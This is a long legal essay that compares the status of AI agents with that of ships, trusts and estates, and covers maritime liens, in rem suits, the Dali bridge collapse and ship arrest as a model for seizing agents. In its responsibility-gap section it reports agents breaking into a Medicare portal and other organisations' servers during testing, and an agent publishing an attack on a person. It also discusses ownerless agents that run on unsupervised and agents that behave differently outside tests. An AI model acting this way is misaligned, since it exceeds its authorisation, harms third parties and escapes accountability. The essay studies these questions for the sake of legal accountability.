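# Ships, trusts and estates as templates for the legal status of AI

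## Legal status without full personhood

A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights and duties in its own name, such as a human being or a company. Cars, dogs and computer programs are not legal persons, but they still have a legal status because people can own them, statutes can limit what the owners do with them, and a court can order their sale or destruction. The law also has long-established ways to manage property that causes harm, has debts against it or needs looking after. A court officer can seize a ship to secure a claim over a collision. Trustees can run a fund for a stated purpose even if it has no beneficiary. An executor or administrator collects a dead person's assets and pays the debts, and a guardian can sell a house for an owner who can no longer understand the sale.

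The legal arrangements for ships, trusts and estates are relevant to AI agents, which are software systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser or a bank account, without a human approving each step. Such a system can do damage, run up bills and become something that people rely on. Much of the legal writing about AI concerns whether the system should become a legal person. The older arrangements settle some of the same practical problems one at a time, often without addressing legal personhood.

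### Personhood as a bundle

Western legal systems largely agree on who their persons are, but there is less agreement on what "person" means. In *Legal Personhood*, Kurki (2023) divides legal persons into natural persons, meaning human beings from birth, and artificial persons, such as limited companies and states. The American jurist John Chipman Gray gave the classic definition of a person as a subject of legal rights and duties in *The Nature and Sources of the Law* (1909). Kurki calls definitions of this kind the Orthodox View. One version requires only a single right or duty, while another requires both rights and duties.

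The choice of version can matter in court. In 2014 a New York court declined to give chimpanzees the rights of persons, on the ground that they cannot bear duties. Kurki points out that the same reasoning would exclude infants, whom every lawyer counts as persons. The looser version is too broad. Animal welfare statutes protect the interests of animals, so on one common theory of rights animals already have some, yet few lawyers would call them legal persons. Slaves in the American South before the Civil War could appeal against criminal convictions, though the law classed them as property for most purposes.

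Kurki's alternative is the Bundle Theory. Lawyers already analyse ownership as a bundle of separate rights, so someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. Kurki divides personhood in the same way into "incidents" that a legal system can grant or withhold one by one. The passive incidents, which require no ability to act, include protection of life and liberty, the capacity to own property, immunity from being owned, and standing to sue. An infant has all of these, and a representative exercises them for the infant. The active incidents are the competence to make contracts and similar decisions without a representative, and legal responsibility for crimes and torts (civil wrongs, such as negligence, for which the wrongdoer owes compensation). An adult of sound mind normally has both kinds.

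Under this theory, an AI system could have some of a legal person's rights and duties without the others. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor compare two such partial bundles in *AI as Legal Persons*. An AI system modelled on a child or an incapacitated adult would be protected against harm but could not make contracts by itself. One modelled on a company could make contracts and sue, but would have little protection. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki (2019) imagines a legislature that believes household robots feel pain and bans gratuitous cruelty to them. Under the Orthodox View, that statute alone might make the robots legal persons. Kurki doubts this, and thinks they would probably qualify only if nobody could own them and their protections were so wide that trying to switch one off counted as attempted homicide.

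Kurki concedes that the Bundle Theory gives no sharp line between persons and everything else. This is awkward for a judge who has to decide whether a chimpanzee is a person, but less of a problem for a legislator, who has to spell out the particular rights and duties anyway.

Scholars disagree about how freely the bundle of rights and duties that makes up legal personhood can be divided. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) regard personhood as a tool that communities shape to solve practical problems, and they would let legislators combine its parts at will. A society could make an AI system subject to sanctions, for example, without giving it a vote or supposing that it is conscious. Kurki's view in the 2019 chapter is more restrictive. An AI system could be a purely passive person, as an infant is, only if it had ultimate value, meaning that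 it mattered for its own sake. Without such value, it could be a person only by bearing duties or exercising legal powers.

### How the law treats AI systems now

For now, AI systems are at the other end of the scale. The software and the machines that run it are somebody's property, and companies sell them as products or services. Leibo and colleagues describe the usual rule for machines. If a car works as specified and hits someone, the driver is responsible. If the brakes fail because the manufacturer installed them badly, the manufacturer may be at fault. With AI, responsibility could fall on the developer, the company that trained the underlying model; the operator, the person or company that deploys the system and runs it day to day; or the user who gives it a task. One company can be all three.

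Trading programs conclude deals with one another every day, and statutes such as the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act make those deals valid without treating the programs as parties. Chesterman (2026) writes in *From Slaves to Synths?* that a program's mistakes legally count as mistakes by its user or principal (the person for whom an agent acts), much as people have to answer for their own slips of the pen.

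Chesterman argues that most states could give AI systems legal personality, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Novelli and colleagues expect courts to wait for legislation before granting it, and they find that the European Union's rules on privacy, liability and cybersecurity tend to work against AI personhood.

### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap arises when existing rules hold nobody responsible for a harm. The argument that AI creates such gaps starts from negligence law, under which a victim normally has to show that someone failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. An AI agent chooses its own steps toward a goal, so its operator can say that nobody told it to take the harmful one. Its developer can say that the model was general-purpose and that someone else chose this use. Both may be telling the truth. Leibo and colleagues add that the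 owner keeps the profits while third parties bear the risk.

Chesterman accepts that the traditional rules presume a chain of human causation, which autonomous systems weaken, but thinks existing law can cope in the short term. Legislators would have to make code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight and require financial security against harm. On this view, personhood could make matters worse. If a self-driving car were a person, its manufacturer could tell victims to collect from the car, which might own nothing.

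The agent incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 provide some evidence of how wide the gap is. The best documented concerns Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. On 19 June an agent was researching medical spending inside OpenAI, without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by the agency Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of past runs. On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, at an address for security tip-offs from the public, and reported no evidence that the model had reached patient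 records or personal information.

The responsible party was easy to identify because OpenAI was both developer and operator. The same was true in other cases. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that an OpenAI system broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for sharing AI models, and that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations during testing. Meta and Google disclosed similar incidents. But the companies came forward themselves, and in the Medicare case the government heard about the breach twelve weeks late. If a company had kept quiet, its victims might not have known whom to suspect.

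Fault was harder to establish than identity. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes the lawyer Blaine Hattie, who explained that an agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the intent or knowledge of whoever deployed it, which is very difficult if the agent did something its operator neither directed nor foresaw. American prosecutors face a similar obstacle because the main US hacking statute requires that the offender acted knowingly or intentionally. Kiran Raj, a former Justice Department official, told Tucker that an agent's apparent intentions would be hard to attribute to the company. But Michael Zweiback, a former chief of the cyber section at the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, said the Justice Department does have statutes it could use against a company that tested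 its agents recklessly.

These are obstacles to criminal punishment. Compensation is a separate matter, and Tucker reports that civil lawsuits remain possible. Legislators can also change what a prosecutor has to prove. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident, and the Guardian reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over it. One recommendation is to explore a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply when a company's AI model engages in harmful conduct that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. Such an offence would put a new duty on the company, which is already a legal person, without changing the legal status of the AI agent.

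That remedy requires a company to put the duty on. It doesn't cover an ownerless agent, meaning an AI agent that keeps running although no responsible person can be found, perhaps because its owner has died. A case from early 2026 came fairly close. An agent named "MJ Rathbun", set up to contribute to scientific software, published an attack on someone. Jonas (2026) recounts in *The Accountability Gap* that its operator eventually came forward, but only anonymously, and denied having ordered the attack or read it before it was published. A victim who wanted to sue would still have had to find out who the operator was.

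Leibo and colleagues think that such cases will inevitably become more common, because owners die and because some will hide behind shell companies or decentralised networks. The incidents in Tucker's report do not so far support this forecast. Technical measures may also shrink the problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes credentials that lapse once an agent loses contact with its principal, and a registry that rejects any agent of ambiguous ownership. Systems that check credentials would then reject the agent, though it could presumably carry on using systems that don't. The gap therefore looks real but fairly narrow, since legislators can mostly close it with ordinary duties except where an agent has no owner.

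### Four questions to ask of any status

A legal status for AI has to do more than establish who is to blame. Four questions help compare one status with another.

Control is the power to make daily decisions about a system: which tasks it takes on, which accounts and data it can reach, how much it may spend, and which steps need human approval. The operator usually has control.

Shutdown authority is the power to pause, withdraw or delete a system. A pause is reversible. Withdrawal takes the system out of service but keeps its software and stored memory, so that someone could inspect or restart it. Deletion is final, and may destroy evidence as well as whatever people valued in the system. People other than the one with daily control may also hold these powers. For example, a clinic might run a booking agent that the developer can cut off without asking the clinic, because the developer's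 servers host the underlying model. A court might be able to order a pause but have no say in which appointments the agent books.

Liability concerns who pays for the harm a system does, from which assets and up to what limit. The party who pays may not be the one to blame, since an insurer pays without having done anything wrong and a careless operator may be unable to pay.

Protection of interests concerns whose benefit the person in control must serve, and who can go to court if that person fails to. The word "interests" has two senses here that are easily confused. In one, an AI system might have interests of its own, as an animal has an interest in not suffering. Whether any AI system does, or ever could, is disputed. Kurki's 2019 chapter contrasts Joanna Bryson, who argues that robots should be treated as slaves, with several philosophers who expect that people will eventually owe moral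 duties to machines.

People's interests in a system are much less mysterious. Its owner has money in it, its users depend on its work, and some of them may be attached to it. Leibo and colleagues recall that US soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave names and battlefield promotions to the robots that accompanied their units, and risked their lives to protect them, though they knew the machines could not suffer. They also imagine a family that has spent decades consulting an AI system trained on a dead matriarch's diaries and messages. A rule against deleting that system could exist entirely for the family's sake. In Kurki's terms, the duty would pertain to the AI system but be owed to the family.

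To protect people's reliance on an AI system, a legislator needs to study only the people. A rule that protects the system for its own sake assumes that it has interests of its own, which is disputed. People's attachment to a system can also be manipulated. Leibo and colleagues warn that developers decide how humanlike a system seems and have commercial reasons to make it more so. They want regulators to focus on reducing conflict between humans and to disregard the supposed feelings of machines.

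### The four templates

Four legal arrangements serve as templates for the status of AI systems. A claimant can sue a ship itself, and a court can have it seized and sold to pay the claim. In a trust, a trustee holds assets and must use them for the benefit of others or for a stated purpose. In an estate, an executor or administrator collects a dead person's assets, pays the debts and distributes the rest. Under guardianship, a court-appointed guardian makes decisions for a ward who cannot make them alone. The main alternative to all four is to give the AI system a company or a legal personality of its own.

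The label "non-personal" fits some of the four templates better than others. US courts personify ships, treating the vessel itself as the wrongdoer and the defendant, but a ship holds very little of Kurki's bundle, and people buy and sell it. The common law (the judge-made law of England and of the countries that inherited it) does not treat a trust or an estate as a person. The trustee or personal representative holds the assets and goes to court.

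Guardianship is the worst fit for "legal status without full personhood", because a ward is already a person. As Novelli and colleagues note, incapacitated adults remain persons in law even though they need guardians to make contracts or start lawsuits for them. A guardian exercises rights the ward already has, and an AI system has none, so a legislator would have to create some before using this template. Leibo and colleagues accept that consequence and write that an AI system under guardianship becomes a limited person.

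## Suing the ship: liability that attaches to a thing

Someone whose fishing boat has sunk after a collision with a cargo ship can sue the ship's owner. That lawsuit is in personam, meaning it names a person and a judgment can reach everything the person has. Admiralty law, which covers ships and sea trade, also lets the victim sue in rem, with the ship itself as the defendant, and collect the judgment out of the ship's value. Suing the ship may be the only way to get paid if the victim cannot find the owner or would lose against the owner.

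### From collision to lawsuit

A collision, an unpaid fuel bill or unpaid wages can create a maritime lien, a claim that attaches to the ship. Anderson (2023), in *The Sea Corporation*, takes the standard definition from a 1940 treatise by Griffith Price, which describes the lien as a privileged claim on maritime property for a service to that property or an injury it caused. The lien exists from the moment the claim arises, without registration or notice, so some lawyers call it a "secret lien".

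If the owner sells the ship, the lien goes with it, even if the buyer paid a fair price and had never heard of the collision. The steamer Bold Buccleugh was sold to such a buyer after it sank a sailing ship in the Humber estuary in England. In 1851 the Privy Council in London allowed the victims to recover from the steamer, although its new owner had nothing to do with the accident.

The last step is the suit in rem. In the United States, the claimant files it in federal court, and a court officer arrests (seizes) the ship to secure the claim. The owner can then defend the ship in court. If nobody does, the court can sell it and pay the claimants from the proceeds. Only an admiralty proceeding of this kind can extinguish the lien.

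Anderson thinks these rules mostly gave legal form to what creditors had long done. A ship in port is valuable and within reach, while its owners may be abroad or unknown. The owners come forward to defend the ship if it is worth more than the claim. If it is worth less, they abandon it and the claimant gets only the ship, so the arrangement depends on the ship having value.

### A liable ship and a blameless owner

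American courts have held ships liable even when their owners had done nothing wrong. Chief Justice John Marshall gave an early statement of the idea in *The Little Charles* (1818), when the government wanted to confiscate a ship for breaking a trade embargo. Marshall treated the offence as the vessel's own, so it did not matter whether the owner had authorised the voyage or forbidden it. He accepted that wood, iron and sails cannot break a law by themselves, but he thought a ship could break one through the crew who set it in motion and the master (the captain) who directs them.

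*The China* (1868) applied similar reasoning to a collision. New York law required ships to take on a licensed local pilot, and the pilot's negligence caused the steamship China to hit another vessel. An employer is normally liable for an employee's negligence, but the ship's owner had not chosen the pilot and could not have refused one. The US Supreme Court still held the ship liable.

In *The Barnstable* (1901), the ship was in the possession of a charterer, someone who had hired it. The Court treated the ship as liable for the negligence of anyone lawfully in possession of it, whether owner or charterer. The victim of a collision therefore doesn't have to work out who employed the crew before suing. The same rule would help someone harmed by an AI agent that one company owns and another runs.

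The best-known account of the ship as a legal actor comes from *Tucker v. Alexandroff* (1902), a case about a Russian sailor who deserted in Philadelphia before shipbuilders there had finished his ship, a cruiser. Justice Henry Brown wrote that a ship "is born when she is launched". Before then it is ordinary property. Afterwards it can make contracts, commit torts and owe damages for them, and its agents need not be the owner's agents. The ship can therefore owe money that the owner does not. The case did not decide who should pay for harm, so *The China* and *The Barnstable* are better authority on that point.

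Although a ship can be sued, Anderson notes that American courts have never let one sue for itself. The owner has to sue in the owner's name. In *Steamboat Burns* (1869), the Supreme Court refused to let a steamboat seek review of a judgment in its own name. In terms of Kurki's bundle, a ship has some of a person's liabilities and hardly any of the rights. If an AI agent had the same status, its victims could sue it, but nobody could go to court on the agent's behalf to stop the operator from deleting it.

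In all the liability cases, a human being had done something wrong. A master broke an embargo, or a pilot or a charterer's crew steered badly. Suing the ship saves the victim from having to connect that fault to the owner, but the victim of a collision still has to prove that somebody was negligent.

### Asset partitioning without a company

Many American lawyers came to find the personified ship embarrassing. Judge Learned Hand called the idea "an animistic survival from remote times" in 1931. Grant Gilmore and Charles Black, in the leading American treatise, thought it had never been much more than a literary theme. Anderson defends the idea on economic grounds, arguing that the maritime lien does the same job as a company's separate legal personality, and did it before companies were generally available.

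Asset partitioning separates a pool of assets so that its creditors and its owner's creditors have different claims on it. Suppose five merchants own a ship together and one of them goes bankrupt over a failed shop. If that merchant's creditors could seize the ship, suppliers couldn't safely sell it fuel on credit without first investigating all five merchants. The merchants could agree among themselves to keep the ship separate from their other affairs, but their contract wouldn't bind the shop's creditors, who never signed it. Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman argued in 2000 that company law's essential contribution is to solve this problem, because contracts cannot.

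Ordinary secured loans cannot easily solve this problem either. Every new creditor of the ship would have to file a notice and would normally rank behind creditors who had filed earlier. The maritime lien avoids both difficulties. It attaches to each qualifying claim without any filing, and it binds everyone, including people who have never dealt with the ship, so the fuel supplier can collect from the ship ahead of the shop's creditors.

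The lien alone did not stop one merchant, or that merchant's creditors, from forcing a sale of the ship. Anderson finds protection against this in the rules on co-ownership. Owners with a majority of the shares decided how to use the ship, and American courts would order a sale over a disagreement only if the owners were equally divided. This combination of lien and co-ownership rules was in place by the mid-nineteenth century, when many American businesses still could not freely form companies.

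Anderson bases all this on property law. The lien is a property right in the ship, so it holds against the world, whereas a contract creates rights against the other party. No legislature had to grant a charter. The pool of assets can also include more than the hull. Freight, the money customers pay to have their cargo carried, is part of it, and a federal appeals court decided in 2001 that even a fishing permit could be. For these purposes, the ship remains the same ship after repairs have replaced every plank.

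The argument explains what the lien does more convincingly than why it survived. Anderson infers from the resemblance between ships and companies that both forms lasted because they were efficient, but concedes that there is no evidence that the company descended from the ship. The account of how the lien works is still useful for AI. A legislature could reserve a pool of money for an AI agent's victims by giving them a lien on the money, without having to let the agent own property or bring lawsuits.

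### The order of payment

When a ship sells for less than the claims against it, the order of priority determines who gets paid. Maritime liens rank ahead of liens under land-based law and the claims of the owner's personal creditors. Among maritime liens, claims for harm done by the ship generally rank ahead of contract claims, and sailors' wages also have special priority.

Anderson thinks company law could learn from admiralty law. A fuel supplier can check a ship's finances and, if they are weak, charge more or demand cash, but a fisherman has no such chance before the ship sinks his boat. When an ordinary company becomes insolvent, a bank with security over its assets will usually collect before the people the company has injured. Legal scholars have long proposed paying the injured first, and admiralty law already does this.

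Between liens of the same class, later ones are normally paid before earlier ones, the reverse of the usual rule on land. The traditional justification is that the latest supplier kept the ship going and so preserved its value for the earlier lienholders.

In an invented example, a ship sells for $10 million. Collision victims have claims of $6 million, and two fuel suppliers are owed $3 million each, one for a sale in January and the other for a sale in March. The owner also owes a bank $5 million on an unsecured personal loan. The victims receive their $6 million and the March supplier its $3 million. The January supplier gets the last $1 million, and the bank gets nothing. The sums are harder in practice because the US Ship Mortgage Act put ship mortgages ahead of some maritime liens. Anderson would prefer liens of the same class to rank equally, as a company's ordinary creditors do, but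 accepts that the old rule may have advantages that scholars have missed.

### The cap on the owner's liability

A claimant who sues in rem cannot collect more than the ship is worth. The owner may also be personally liable, but under the US Limitation of Liability Act of 1851, it can ask a federal court to cap its liability at the value of the ship plus the pending freight. Most defendants have no such privilege. *Baltimore's Key Bridge Collapsed*, a guide by the law firm Husch Blackwell, explains that courts value the ship at the end of the voyage. If the accident ended the voyage, they use the value of the damaged ship, so a ship that sinks may leave almost nothing for claimants to share. *The Bridge is Falling*, a law review article, describes how the owner's petition also gathers all the claims into one proceeding.

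The owner loses the cap if the fault occurred with its "privity or knowledge", roughly meaning that the owner took part in the fault or knew about it. If the owner is a company, courts look at what its senior managers did and knew. A helmsman's mistake would usually leave the cap in place, but the owner would probably lose it if head office sent the ship out knowing that its steering was defective. Anderson compares this exception with the rule under which courts sometimes make shareholders pay a company's debts.

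The cap also does not protect owners from liability on contracts they made personally. Under the "flotilla doctrine", a court can add together the values of several vessels working on the same job to set the cap. AI might need a similar rule, since an operator can divide one task among hundreds of agents, each with very little money.

### The Dali

The container ship Dali lost power as it left Baltimore on 26 March 2024 and hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The bridge collapsed, and six construction workers died. Six days later the ship's owner, Grace Ocean, and its manager, Synergy Marine, asked a federal court in Maryland to clear them of liability or else to cap it. Grace Ocean and Synergy Marine's *Petition for Exoneration from or Limitation of Liability* (2024) contains the calculation:

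| Item | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Value of the ship before the accident | $90.00 million |
| Less estimated repairs | −$28.00 million |
| Less estimated salvage costs | −$19.50 million |
| Plus pending freight (36 days at $32,500 a day) | +$1.17 million |
| **Cap requested** | **$43.67 million** |

The companies denied any fault and argued, in the alternative, that any fault had occurred without their privity or knowledge. A marine insurer, the Britannia Steam Ship Insurance Association Europe, promised the court it would pay up to the capped amount, with 6 per cent interest.

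The companies have since agreed to pay far more than the cap. The Justice Department's *U.S. Reaches Settlement For Over $100m In Civil Lawsuit* reports that the US government settled its $103.08 million claim for disaster response costs in October 2024 for $101.98 million, more than twice the cap. Part of that claim relied on the Oil Pollution Act, which has its own liability rules, so the settlement is weak evidence about the cap. Maryland's claim is a better test. The state settled in May 2026 for $2.25 billion, more than fifty times the cap, according to the Maryland Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Brown Announces Final Settlement with Owners and Operators* (2026).

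No trial has tested the companies' right to the cap. Kunzelman (2026), in *After Multiple Settlements, Judge Delays Civil Trial Over Baltimore Bridge Collapse*, reports that the workers' families settled for undisclosed sums shortly before a trial due to open on 1 June, and that Judge James Bredar then postponed the trial indefinitely. None of the civil settlements admits wrongdoing, so they do not prove that the cap would have failed, but they suggest that the companies and their insurers were unwilling to rely on it. Maryland considered the companies' resources and insurance limits when it decided what to accept, and these affected the size of the settlement much more than the value of the damaged ship did.

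Most of the remaining civil claims failed for a different reason. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Dismisses Most of Remaining Dali Civil Damage Claims* reports that the parties had settled or dropped all but 10 of the original 54 claims by 25 August 2026, when Bredar ruled on the rest. He applied a 1927 Supreme Court decision under which people generally cannot recover financial losses from negligence unless the negligence also damaged their own property. Longshoremen who lost work and businesses that lost trade therefore got nothing. *Judge Throws Out Bulk of Economic Claims Over Baltimore Bridge Tragedy* (Simpson, 2026) lists the surviving claims: the city's over a water main, the county's over its waterways and shoreline, and four over damaged cargo. AI agents may often cause purely financial losses, for example by shutting down a service that other businesses use. Making the agent a defendant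 would not help those businesses if a similar rule still applied.

Federal investigators traced the blackout to a loose signal wire and found the shipbuilder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, partly at fault. Maryland intends to sue the builder and would keep the first $50 million it recovers, then split the rest equally with the ship's owner and manager, according to WCBM's *Dali companies could get money back under $2.25B MD settlement* (2026). The owner and manager have also sued the builder, but a federal judge in Pennsylvania ruled on 3 August that the case belonged in another forum, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere*. Law360's *Shipbuilder Must Face Bridge Wreck Suit In US, 3rd Circ. Told* reports that they asked an appeals court in late October to revive it.

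In May 2026 prosecutors brought criminal charges against two Synergy companies and the ship's technical superintendent, including misconduct causing death and failing to report a hazardous condition. WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* gives October 2027 as the trial date.

### The English view

English courts once treated ships much as American courts do. Anderson reads *The Bold Buccleugh* (1851) as endorsing the personification of the ship, and says English courts began to retreat from this view with *The Dictator* (1892). Since then, English judges have mostly regarded the suit in rem as a procedure for bringing the owner to court.

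The House of Lords fully adopted this view in *The Indian Grace (No 2)* in 1997. A fire had broken out on a ship carrying artillery shells that the Indian government had bought. The government sued the shipowner in India over a few missing shells and won a small sum. It then sued in rem in England over the rest of the cargo, for much more. An English statute barred a second lawsuit between the same parties on the same cause of action. The government argued that the parties were different, because it had sued a company in India and was suing a ship in England. The House of Lords held that a suit in rem is a suit against the owner from the moment the court has jurisdiction, so the statute barred the second suit.

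The choice of theory can decide who gets paid. In *The Halcyon Isle* (1980), a New York shipyard had repaired a ship and had a maritime lien for its bill under American law. English law gives ship repairers no such lien. The Privy Council applied the English rule, so the shipyard ranked behind a bank that held a mortgage on the ship. The dissenting judges thought the lien was a property right that the shipyard had acquired in New York and should have kept after the ship left. American and English law differed in a similar way over compulsory pilots. At the time of *The China*, English law excused both ship and owner if the pilot alone was to blame.

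English law still lets a lien for collision damage follow a ship to an innocent buyer, which is hard to reconcile with the English view that the lawsuit is really about the owner's liability. A defender of that view could reply that the buyer risks only the ship and can give it up.

The disagreement may not matter much for an AI agent with an owner, because a suit under either theory puts pressure on the owner to appear. It matters more for an ownerless agent, because if a suit in rem is a way of reaching the owner, as the English theory holds, the suit has no real defendant. An English court can still sell an undefended ship and pay the claimant, so the procedure might work in practice. But the English theory gives no reason why an agent should be liable when no person is. A legislator who wanted that result would have to borrow from the American cases.

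### Answerable agents

Leibo and colleagues do borrow from them. One of their examples is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running for years after its owner dies, and then causes harm. Another is an agent built from open-source code contributed by developers around the world, so no single developer is clearly responsible when it manipulates a market or disrupts a supply chain.

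Leibo and colleagues compare ownerless AI agents to ships whose owners were foreign, or hid behind shell companies in countries that would not cooperate. Maritime law let victims sue the ship itself, and nobody had to believe that the ship was conscious. Leibo and colleagues propose granting ownerless agents a form of legal personhood so that a court could likewise give judgment against an agent and seize its operating capital. They also suggest that a court could "arrest" the agent's core software, which raises separate technical problems.

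A defendant also has to be identifiable, which Leibo and colleagues call "addressability". People can be identified by their bodies, names and identity documents, and companies by their registered offices. An AI agent could have an entry in an official register, or a cryptographic identity that other systems can check. Without some such identifier, a claimant could not show that the agent in court was the one that caused the damage.

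The proposal addresses a real problem, since a victim may have nobody to sue. But it goes further than the ship analogy requires. Even in American law, a ship has no general legal personality, as the steamboat's failed attempt to seek review shows. A lien on an agent's money would give victims most of what they need.

The analogy also leaves the question of fault open. The court in *The China* could ask whether the pilot had been careless because there are established standards for piloting a ship. If an ownerless agent takes a harmful step on its own, there may be no careless human. A legislator would have to either make the agent's assets answerable for any harm it causes, regardless of fault, or define what counts as carelessness in software. The first option is simpler, but it would go further than the rule for collisions between ships, where the victim has to show negligence.

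### An agent with nothing to seize

The most serious difficulty is that the thing being sued may be worth far less than the damage it caused. The Dali, a 300-metre ship on the Singapore register, had hull insurance of $90 million and another insurer ready to give the court security within a week, but the ship's value would have covered only a small fraction of the damage. An AI agent may have no more than a few weeks' server fees in an account. If it has $3,000 and causes a loss of $400,000, the victim recovers less than one cent on the dollar, however good the legal claim.

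The software may add little to the total. If the agent runs on a model that anyone can download for free, a forced sale of its copy will raise almost nothing. If it runs on a commercial model, the model is the developer's property. Under the American cases a lien can attach to a ship regardless of who owns it, so a statute that treated the model as part of the agent would expose the developer's most valuable asset to claims over one customer's use of it. A narrower definition would cover only the agent's account, its stored memory and perhaps its access rights, by analogy with the fishing permit. That would be fairer to the developer but leave victims with very little. A legislator who wants the developer to pay can make the developer liable directly.

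A shipping business needs a ship, so its main asset regularly comes within reach of a court. AI agents lack this safeguard because they can do a great deal of damage without owning anything. An operator could move an agent's earnings to another account every evening, and a liability cap based on the agent's own assets would reward doing so. Companies with too little capital create the same problem.

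Compulsory registration and insurance would help. With $1 million of cover, the victim in the example could recover the full $400,000 even if the agent had little money of its own. The maritime order of payment might help enforce the insurance requirement. If victims were paid before the company that rents the agent its servers, that company would risk losing its fees whenever an uninsured agent did harm, so it would have a reason to ask for proof of insurance first. The agent's other suppliers would have the same incentive.

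This is less certain to work for ownerless agents. An agent that pays for its own servers could presumably pay insurance premiums too, but an insurer would probably charge heavily or refuse cover if nobody supervised the agent or could stop it. The agents most likely to be insured are therefore the ones with a known operator, whom the victim could usually sue anyway.

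## Arresting a ship, and whether software can be arrested

A lawsuit against a ship is of little use if the ship has sailed by the time the court gives judgment. Arrest keeps it in port. The claimant rarely wants the ship itself. Usually the claimant wants the owner to appear and pay, so an arrest often ends when the owner offers a bond.

### From sworn complaint to sale

In the United States, the Supplemental Admiralty Rules, printed at the end of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, set out the procedure for arresting a ship. The claimant files a sworn complaint that describes the ship, explains how the claim arose, and states that the ship is in the court's district or will be there during the case. A judge reviews the papers and, if the conditions for a suit in rem appear to exist, must order a warrant. The owner gets no hearing at this stage, presumably because an owner with advance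 warning would move the ship. In an emergency, the claimant can get the warrant from the court clerk without a judge's review, but must justify the urgency afterwards if the owner objects.

A US marshal, a federal law enforcement officer, then takes the ship into custody and can ask customs not to clear it for departure. If taking possession is impractical, the marshal posts the papers on the ship instead. In *Fluence Energy, LLC v. M/V/BBC Finland* (2021), a southern California case, the marshals could not take control of the ship because of safety problems on board, so they posted the warrant and made sure the ship stayed in port.

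Marshals are badly equipped to look after an arrested ship. According to Mondaq's *The Absentee Custodian*, the claimant therefore usually proposes a private "substitute custodian" for the court to approve. The claimant also pays for custody up front. Under the Eastern District of Michigan's local rule *LR E.1*, the marshal collects the cost of insurance and ten days' keeping before the arrest. The claimant in the BBC Finland case submitted conflicting estimates for its custodian, one of them $39,750 plus $5,000 a day. In *Shultz v. M/V ELINOR*, the court made the claimant responsible for all the custody and dockage fees. If the ship is sold, court-approved custody expenses are paid from the proceeds before the mortgage, so the claimant may get this money back. But someone with a $20,000 claim could easily spend more than that on keeping the ship.

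The owner's first chance to object comes after the arrest. Anyone who claims an interest in the ship can have a prompt hearing, at which the party that had the ship arrested must show why the arrest should stand. An owner who wants to defend the ship has 14 days to file a sworn statement of its interest, unless the court allows longer, and another 21 days to answer the complaint.

Most owners want the ship back while the case continues. Under the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure*, they can get it back by giving security, usually a bond from an insurer or bank. If the two sides cannot agree on an amount, the court sets one that covers the claim, interest and costs, up to twice the claim or the value of the ship, whichever is smaller. For a $400,000 claim, the maximum is $800,000 if the ship is worth $10 million, and $250,000 if the ship is worth $250,000. Once the owner gives security, the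 ship can sail, and the claimant collects from the security if the claim succeeds.

If nobody offers security, the court can sell the ship, sometimes before it has decided the case. The *Supplemental Rules for Admiralty or Maritime Claims and Asset Forfeiture Actions* let the claimant or the custodian ask for an early sale when the ship is deteriorating, when keeping it costs too much, or when its release has taken unreasonably long. The buyer takes the ship free of old liens, since a buyer who had to worry about secret liens would bid much less. The lienholders' claims move to the sale money in the same order of priority.

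### The 1952 and 1999 conventions

The *International Convention relating to the arrest of seagoing ships* (1952) and the *International Convention on Arrest of Ships, 1999* set common rules for arrest, though the United States has joined neither. Both define arrest as a court's detention of a ship to secure a maritime claim, which excludes seizing a ship to enforce a judgment the claimant has already won. Both allow arrest only for the types of claim they list, so a landlord owed rent on the shipowner's office could not use either treaty to arrest the ship. The 1952 list has 17 entries, including collision damage, salvage, wages and mortgages. The 1999 list has 22 and adds environmental damage, unpaid insurance premiums and the cost of dealing with abandoned ships.

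The two conventions differ mainly in how they protect the owner. The 1952 convention does not limit the security a court may demand, and it leaves compensation for wrongful arrest to national law. The 1999 convention caps the security at the ship's value and lets the court require the claimant to give security for the owner's losses in case the arrest proves unjustified. Steamship Mutual, a ship insurer, regards this as extending the older protection, which was aimed at arrests in bad faith, to mistaken ones. A law on arresting AI agents would probably need something similar, because otherwise a competitor with a weak claim could take a busy system offline at little risk.

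Both treaties also let a claimant arrest a different ship with the same owner, known as a sister ship. A similar rule for AI would let someone harmed by an agent whose account is empty arrest the account of another agent with the same owner. The claimant would need to know who the common owner is, so the rule would not help against an ownerless agent.

### Detention by safety inspectors

Governments also hold ships in port for reasons unrelated to debt. An inspector who finds broken lifeboats or defective steering can detain a ship until the defects are fixed, even if nobody has suffered a loss. The owner cannot end the detention by posting a bond. Neither convention affects these powers.

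This difference matters for AI because a creditor's arrest is a poor way to stop something dangerous. If an agent has caused a loss of $400,000 by breaking into other companies' systems, its operator could post a bond and restart the same agent that afternoon. The bond would secure the victim's claim, but the agent could still harm others. A safety shutdown should end only when someone has found and fixed the fault. That is harder to verify for an AI agent than for a lifeboat. An inspector can test a lifeboat by lowering it into the water, but an agent that passes a test may still behave differently in a situation the test did not cover.

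### When nobody claims the ship

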